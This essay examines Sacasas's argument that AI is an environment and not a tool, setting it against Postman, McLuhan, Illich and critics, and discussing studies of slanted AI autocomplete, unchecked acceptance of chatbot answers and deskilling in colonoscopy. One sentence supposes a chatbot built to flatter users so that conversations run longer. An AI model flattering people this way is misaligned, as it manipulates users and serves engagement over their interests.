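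The historian Leo Marx offered a different correction in a 2010 article, writing that technology, as such, "makes nothing happen", and that people who treat it as a force of its own stop asking who made the decisions. In a footnote to *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, Sacasas agrees that the word "technology" hides responsibility but says, without elaborating, that he departs from some of Marx's claims about the agency of material things. The two positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests. Engineers and executives are responsible for choosing to show a count of likes under every post, and that count now changes how millions of people write, including in ways its designers never planned.

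The blogger zermatist, in *Yes, Media Ecology is Technologically Deterministic*, thinks media ecologists should accept being called technological determinists. Marx and Freud also reduced human affairs to one main cause, and zermatist values media ecology because its practitioners have to make claims that could be wrong. Sacasas's disclaimers put this advantage at risk, because if a medium only changes the conditions, and ideology and economics decide the rest, then almost any outcome is consistent with the theory.

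Researchers can test the claim that new media change a society only if it specifies who will change and when. If digital media weaken trust in institutions, for instance, trust should fall first where mobile internet arrives first, even among places with similar politics and incomes. The economists Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya made this comparison as 3G networks spread across 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Approval of governments fell where coverage grew, as Sacasas would expect, but only where the state did not censor the internet. Coverage also made people more aware of actual corruption. Some people had evidently learned something true about their rulers, so their distrust owed a good deal to the medium's content, which Sacasas's account leaves out.

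### Two objections

Rob Horning, who writes about technology and culture, calls Postman's arguments "basically reactionary" in *The postman always rings twice* because they stop short of criticising capitalism. Postman explained television's success by people's weakness for pleasure and said little about the companies that profited from it. Horning argues that if the fault lies in human nature, resistance becomes a private struggle and regulation looks pointless. He also accuses critics who argue this way of "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that repeats an industry's boasts about its own power as warnings.

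Postman recognized that technology serves particular interests. He wrote that computers had strengthened armies, banks and tax agencies while exposing ordinary people to tracking and junk mail, and that entrepreneurs know better than to reveal a technology's drawbacks. But he concluded that if there was any conspiracy, it was "a culture conspiring against itself". That conclusion supports Horning's complaint because it spreads the blame over everyone.

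Sacasas gives a better reply in *The Tech Backlash We Really Need* (2018), where he argues that a backlash against corporations and bad actors does not address the effects of technologies that work well and that people have accepted. If the users of a social network owned it and ran it without advertising, they would still be answering one another within seconds, in front of an audience. Horning could respond that such owners would have no reason to reward outrage and would probably design the network differently. Both points can be true, since ownership helps explain a platform's design and media ecology helps explain how that design affects its users.

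Sacasas also pays more attention to economics than Postman did. In *Apocalyptic AI*, an issue of his newsletter, he uses Vinsel's term himself and treats AI as an industry that includes labour and capital. He argues that modern societies promised people the freedom to pursue their desires while relying on a system that has to manage those desires for the market. The issue never mentions Postman, and Sacasas seems to have made little direct use of *Technopoly* in writing about AI. Other writers have, including Matt Pearce, who returns to the book in an essay featured on the blog (Roughly) Daily to discuss chatbots, beginning with ELIZA, a 1960s program.

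Alan Jacobs agrees with the critics, which makes his objection more uncomfortable. In *From Tech Critique to Ways of Living* (2021), he groups Postman with Illich, the physicist Ursula Franklin and the philosopher Albert Borgmann. All of them held that powerful technologies dominate the people they should serve, and that people should choose tools that support a good human life. Jacobs calls this critique "cogent and correct" but "utterly powerless", because the critics put it in difficult books that few people read, and most people choose whatever saves effort and keeps them in step with their friends.

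Jacobs thinks the critics also said too little about what a good life would look like, and he turns for help to the philosopher Yuk Hui's interpretation of Daoism. The *Tao Te Ching* describes a village that has boats, carriages and labour-saving tools. The villagers are content without them, so they leave them unused and have no need to smash them or argue against them.

Sacasas does not appear to have answered Jacobs in print. He might say that Illich's idea of conviviality already offers a picture of a good life, and that Sacasas's own essays on shared meals and work done for its own sake add detail to it. He could also question the example of the village, because if a medium is an environment, people have to change it together. The villagers can ignore the boats because their neighbours do, but someone whose employer and bank both require a smartphone cannot ignore the phone.

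Many school systems now restrict phones, and since December 2025 Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. Trousdale writes that the movement around Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, which campaigns for such measures, has embraced Postman's insights. This is some evidence against Jacobs's claim that the critique changes nothing, although the campaigners have relied much more on figures about teenagers' mental health than on anything Postman wrote.

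## McLuhan, Illich and the argument that AI is an environment, not a tool

Two of the essays that Sacasas published in June 2026 apply media ecology to AI. They draw on McLuhan and Illich, and neither mentions Ong or Postman. In *Your AI Is Not a Tool* he answers advice that exasperates him, that AI is just a tool and people only need to learn to use it wisely. His argument has four steps:

1. A person can pick up a tool and put it down again, and stands outside it while using it.
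2. An environment surrounds people and changes them, whatever they intend.
3. AI is an environment.
4. Careful use is therefore no protection against AI's effects.

The claim about environments comes from McLuhan, who called the belief that only the use of a medium counts "the numb stance of the technological idiot". He compared a medium's content to the meat a burglar carries to distract a watchdog. Someone who checks every answer a chatbot gives, for example, may still acquire the habit of asking before thinking, because the checking takes all their attention. Sacasas believes smartphones and social media have demonstrated this for nearly twenty years by deforming even their most "vigilant and virtuous" users.

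These steps establish only that AI changes people, and Sacasas also assumes that it changes them for the worse. A commenter on the essay in The Convivial Society pointed out that some tools improve their users. A violin trains the fingers and the ear, and written language may be the best tool people have invented. Pourdavood and Jacob (2026), in *Reshaping Perception Through Technology*, also describe AI as a medium that reshapes perception, as writing did, but stress the new possibilities it opens.

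### Two meanings of "not neutral"

Sacasas tests his view against a document he otherwise admires, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026). Leo denies that technology is neutral, because it acquires "the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it". Sacasas quotes the philosopher Antón Barba-Kay, who objects that this is exactly what people mean by calling technology neutral, since it makes everything depend on whether people choose well. Leo also calls AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance, which Barba-Kay likens to calling cocaine a valuable drug that people should snort with a pinch of salt.

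Leo and Barba-Kay use "not neutral" in different senses. Leo means that a technology carries the values of the people who make and run it. A company that earns money from long conversations, for example, may build a chatbot that flatters its users whether they want it or not. Barba-Kay means, as McLuhan did, that a technology changes how people perceive and choose, whoever makes it and whatever they use it for. Even if well-meaning people built a chatbot with no bias, advertising or errors, students who let it draft every essay for four years would leave university without having learned to work out what they think by writing.

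Barba-Kay is unfair to Leo. People who call technology neutral usually mean that only the user's choices matter, and Leo denies this by including designers, investors and regulators. But Sacasas rightly notices that Leo's sentence leaves out what the saints' chatbot would do to its users. The cocaine comparison also works less well than Barba-Kay intends. Surgeons still use cocaine to numb the nose, under strict rules about who may handle it. If AI resembles a drug, society could adopt similar rules instead of relying on each user's vigilance.

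### Studies of AI users

Sacasas offers two anecdotes as evidence that AI changes careful users too. A reader at a company with 600,000 employees reports that the teams using AI most carefully are losing the ability to tell a good option from a safe one. A computer scientist told Sacasas that he could feel his judgement shifting. Both may be right, but people are poor judges of what they would have been like without a technology. The reader may also notice the careful teams' failures more because he expected better of them.

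Sacasas also refers to two studies by way of Charley Johnson, in *AI Can Change Your Mind Without You Noticing*. Charley Johnson was answering Steven Johnson, a writer and co-founder of Google's NotebookLM. Steven Johnson says that people worry about "cognitive offloading", or handing their thinking to AI, and overlook "cognitive uploading", in which AI gives them more to think about. He gives a model his drafts and asks what he is missing. Charley Johnson replies that AI can change the minds of even such diligent users.

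Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell tested this fairly directly. In two experiments, they asked more than 2,500 people to write short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, and others received autocomplete suggestions from an AI that the researchers had slanted towards one side. When one participant typed "In my view", the AI added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, and even those who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The researchers also warned people about the bias, before and after they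 wrote, but Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped".

The study supports the claim that care offers little protection, but not McLuhan's reason for it. Participants moved towards whichever side the researchers had chosen, so the information plainly mattered, although Charley Johnson concludes that "the medium is doing the work, not the information", and Sacasas quotes him with approval. The study illustrates Leo's sense of "not neutral" at least as well as McLuhan's.

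Another of its comparisons gives McLuhan more support. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did, so the form had an effect beyond that of the content. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, offers the explanation that a suggestion appears just as the writer is deciding what to say next, and the writer's thoughts then form around it. The researchers acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal.

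Suspicion does protect people in some settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers had ChatGPT try to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. But people can discount a chatbot that argues with them openly more easily than one that suggests half a sentence in their own essay. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, so he evidently thinks some kinds of careful use work.

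The other study, Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), examined what they call cognitive surrender, the adoption of an AI's answer with little or no checking. In their first experiment, they gave 359 people seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

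People who opened the chatbot when it was wrong followed it about 80% of the time. Participants without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71% when it was right and less than a third when it was wrong, and they were more confident in their answers overall. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, points out that the experiments used GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so accepting their answers unchecked leads to fewer errors, but people also have less reason to check.

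Most of these participants were not using AI carefully, so their errors show little about people who do. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Participants who opened the chatbot at most once did about equally well whether it was right or wrong. They could choose not to open it, as they could with any tool, but people in the Cornell study could not avoid the suggestions, which appeared in the text as they typed. Whether AI resembles a tool or an environment therefore depends partly on how a company builds it into a product.

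### A program that does one thing

Both studies gave people a short task and measured their opinions or how many answers they got right. McLuhan claimed that technology steadily changes perception and does not act at "the level of opinion or concepts". Some evidence of such a change comes from medicine and from a kind of AI that looks very much like a tool.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whom Shaw and Nave cite, studied Polish clinics that had begun using AI to mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced the AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 22% when working without it. The study was observational, so something else may also have changed, such as the mix of patients.

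*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment with a similar result. People sorted images by whether dark or light cells were more common, and an AI gave them wrong advice about some images of one type. In a later phase without the AI, they still got 24% of those images wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never had its help. People who had been warned that the AI could make mistakes got 15% wrong. The warning reduced the lasting effect but did not remove it, which is about what one would expect if a moderate version of Sacasas's argument were right.

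A reader of The Convivial Society objected that "AI" is an umbrella term, and that a small program running on one computer and doing one thing can be an extremely useful tool. Sacasas treats changing people and enclosing them as one property, but the colonoscopy program seems to have changed how doctors look at a screen, and it doesn't enclose them, because they can switch it off. If changing its users were enough to make something an environment, hammers and violins would be environments too, and we couldn't call anything a tool.

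A technology encloses people when others organise their lives around it. A chatbot begins to do this when employers set deadlines that assume its help and search engines put its summaries above every result. Even someone who never uses a chatbot then has to keep pace with people who do. Sacasas's description therefore fits general-purpose systems built on large language models, though not every program called AI, and it fits those systems better as more institutions adopt them.

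### AI as an unconscious

In *AI Is Not Conscious, But It Is Becoming Our Unconscious*, Sacasas asks what people inside such an environment stop noticing. He begins with the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people become able to do more things without thinking about them. In 1958, Arendt proposed the opposite, "to think what we are doing". Sacasas accepts Whitehead's point for skills that people have made their own. Athletes repeat dull drills until the movements need no thought, and can then play inventively, but an athlete who had a machine do the drills would never play well. Sacasas wonders whether civilisation begins to decline once people hand over more than a certain amount of their thinking.

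His comparison with the unconscious is partly about action. As people and institutions give tasks to AI agents, more of what happens in society happens without human judgement. A tenant's agent might arrange the date and price of a boiler repair with a landlord's agent without either person reading the exchange. Sacasas grants that opaque systems have existed since at least the industrial age, but thinks they stayed at some distance from ordinary life. Now people start such processes themselves and then have to live with the results.

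The comparison also builds on McLuhan's account of electric media. McLuhan thought that technologies extend the body, as a wheel extends the foot, and that with electric technology people had put outside themselves "a live model of the central nervous system itself". Television, for instance, brings distant events to the eyes and ears almost at once, much as nerves carry sensations. Sacasas adds that this nervous system has since acquired a memory, in the vast quantities of text and images people have stored, and that this memory has been used to train large language models.

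The media theorist Gregory Ulmer called the internet a "prosthesis of our collective unconscious". It holds the half-forgotten stories and images that formed people, and Ulmer hoped people could now examine this material. Sacasas thinks chatbots work against this hope. Someone who searches the stored material may come across something disturbing, whereas a chatbot gives a clear and soothing answer. Sacasas calls the chatbot an "anti-therapist" because it leads people away from self-knowledge.

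In Freud's account, an unconscious wish stays hidden because the person who has it cannot bear to face it. The exchange about the boiler is hidden only from people who haven't opened the log, and the company that runs the agents may well have opened it. Calling this an unconscious makes a question about who keeps records and who may read them sound like a question about the psyche. Sacasas also suggests that a retreat of consciousness may explain some of the anxiety and aggression in public life. He gives no evidence for this, though he presents the whole essay as an attempt to work through an intuition in writing.

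The essay continues Sacasas's argument, made on and off for about ten years, that digital technology re-enchants the world. In an enchanted world, objects have powers that people depend on and fear but do not understand. Sacasas thinks many people now see their devices this way. In a 1917 lecture that gave the classic account of disenchantment, the sociologist Max Weber said that tram passengers seldom know how a tram works but believe they could find out. By that standard a smartphone is not enchanted, since engineers can explain it. A large language model comes closer, because even the people who build one cannot fully explain why it gives a particular answer. AI has therefore strengthened a claim that was somewhat exaggerated when Sacasas first made it.

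### From media literacy to asceticism

Postman trusted schools to teach people about the media environment they fail to notice. Sacasas now rejects "media literacy in a cognitivist mode", which means teaching people facts and concepts about media in the hope that they will choose better. His reason comes from McLuhan. If media act on perception, a class may change a student's opinion of chatbots without changing the reflex of opening one whenever a task gets difficult.

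Sacasas turns to Illich's late work for an alternative. Illich came to think his earlier books were inadequate because they had missed a mid-twentieth-century shift from an age of tools to an age of systems. People cannot stand outside a system the way they can stand apart from a tool. As far as Sacasas knows, Illich never worked out this distinction at length. Illich cared most about what systems do to the senses. In a mid-1990s talk honouring Ellul, he said that the instruments people design to extend their senses end up making the senses useless, and he called for "the disciplined recovery, an asceticism, of a sensual praxis".

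Illich used "asceticism", from the Greek for exercise or training, for practices that retrain the senses. McLuhan trained perception so that people would notice their media, whereas Illich wanted to train it for the sake of friendship, which he thought modern technique had come to obstruct. In a 1996 interview, which Sacasas quotes at the head of *Common Worlds, Common Sense, and the Digital Realm*, Illich tied his hopes to hospitality and to recovering "threshold, table, patience, listening". Having friends to dinner every week gives people practice in attending to faces and voices that no lesson about algorithms can provide.

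Sacasas was already moving in this direction in 2025. *The Waters of Lethe Flow From Our Digital Streams* describes people who pick up a device for some task and minutes later cannot remember what it was, though it does not discuss AI. He traces the word "lethargy" to Lethe, the river of forgetfulness in the Greek underworld. His remedy is to practice remembering what matters most, or simply to refuse to drink from the digital streams.

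In *The Cat in the Tree* (2025), Sacasas contrasted AI-generated content with a creative human act. His example was a cat in an oak tree that he came upon while walking with his children. A reader of The Convivial Society replied that a system with enough data about someone's habits might arrange such an encounter, especially once people wear augmented-reality glasses. The subtitle, "Why AI Content Leaves Us Cold", implies that people can still feel the difference. If Sacasas's later argument is right, they may gradually lose that ability.

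### If the vigilant are changed too

A long-time reader of The Convivial Society found a tension in *Your AI Is Not a Tool*. If these technologies deform even vigilant and virtuous people, training cannot help them, and the essay leads to fatalism. But if training does help, learning what to refuse and when amounts to learning to use AI wisely, which is close to the advice Sacasas wanted to reject.

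Just after the sentence about perception that Sacasas quotes, McLuhan made an exception for the serious artist, who can encounter technology "with impunity" because artists are experts in changes of perception. This exception helps very few people. Sacasas's footnote about Pascal suggests a more general reply. Pascal thought the Stoics wrongly supposed that people can always do what they can do once. Sacasas says the same mistake is made by critics who tell people to be careful with machines that require constant vigilance and seem designed to wear it down. He also compares AI to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a computer with requests until it can no longer respond.

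On this reading, vigilance works, but nobody can keep it up. Someone may check a chatbot's first ten answers thoroughly and the next hundred hardly at all. This claim is weaker than the one about the most vigilant users, and it fits the evidence better. Payment and feedback doubled the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers, but the participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

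Asceticism may succeed where vigilance fails because it requires fewer decisions. Monks get up to pray when a bell rings, so they do not have to decide each morning whether to do it. A former student of Albert Borgmann, commenting on The Convivial Society, described what Borgmann called the Churchill Principle, after Churchill's remark that people shape their buildings and the buildings then shape them. On this principle, people should decide in a calm moment how they want to live and arrange their surroundings to suit, so that they do not have to resist temptation all day. A family that leaves its phones in a drawer during dinner follows this principle, as does a writer who always finishes a first draft before opening a chatbot.

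In "Outsourcing Virtue" (2021), Sacasas criticised the hope that well-designed systems could spare people the effort of being good. He would probably say that the drawer is useful only if the family learns to enjoy talking at dinner, rather than just waiting for the meal to end.

This reply preserves the case for training, but deciding in advance when to use AI is a kind of wise use, so much of the reader's point stands. The reply also helps only people who control their surroundings. Borgmann's former student complains that private firms are putting language models into everyone's surroundings without asking. An employee whose manager requires AI for every report cannot choose to put it away. She would need a union or a law, and *Your AI Is Not a Tool* does not propose either.
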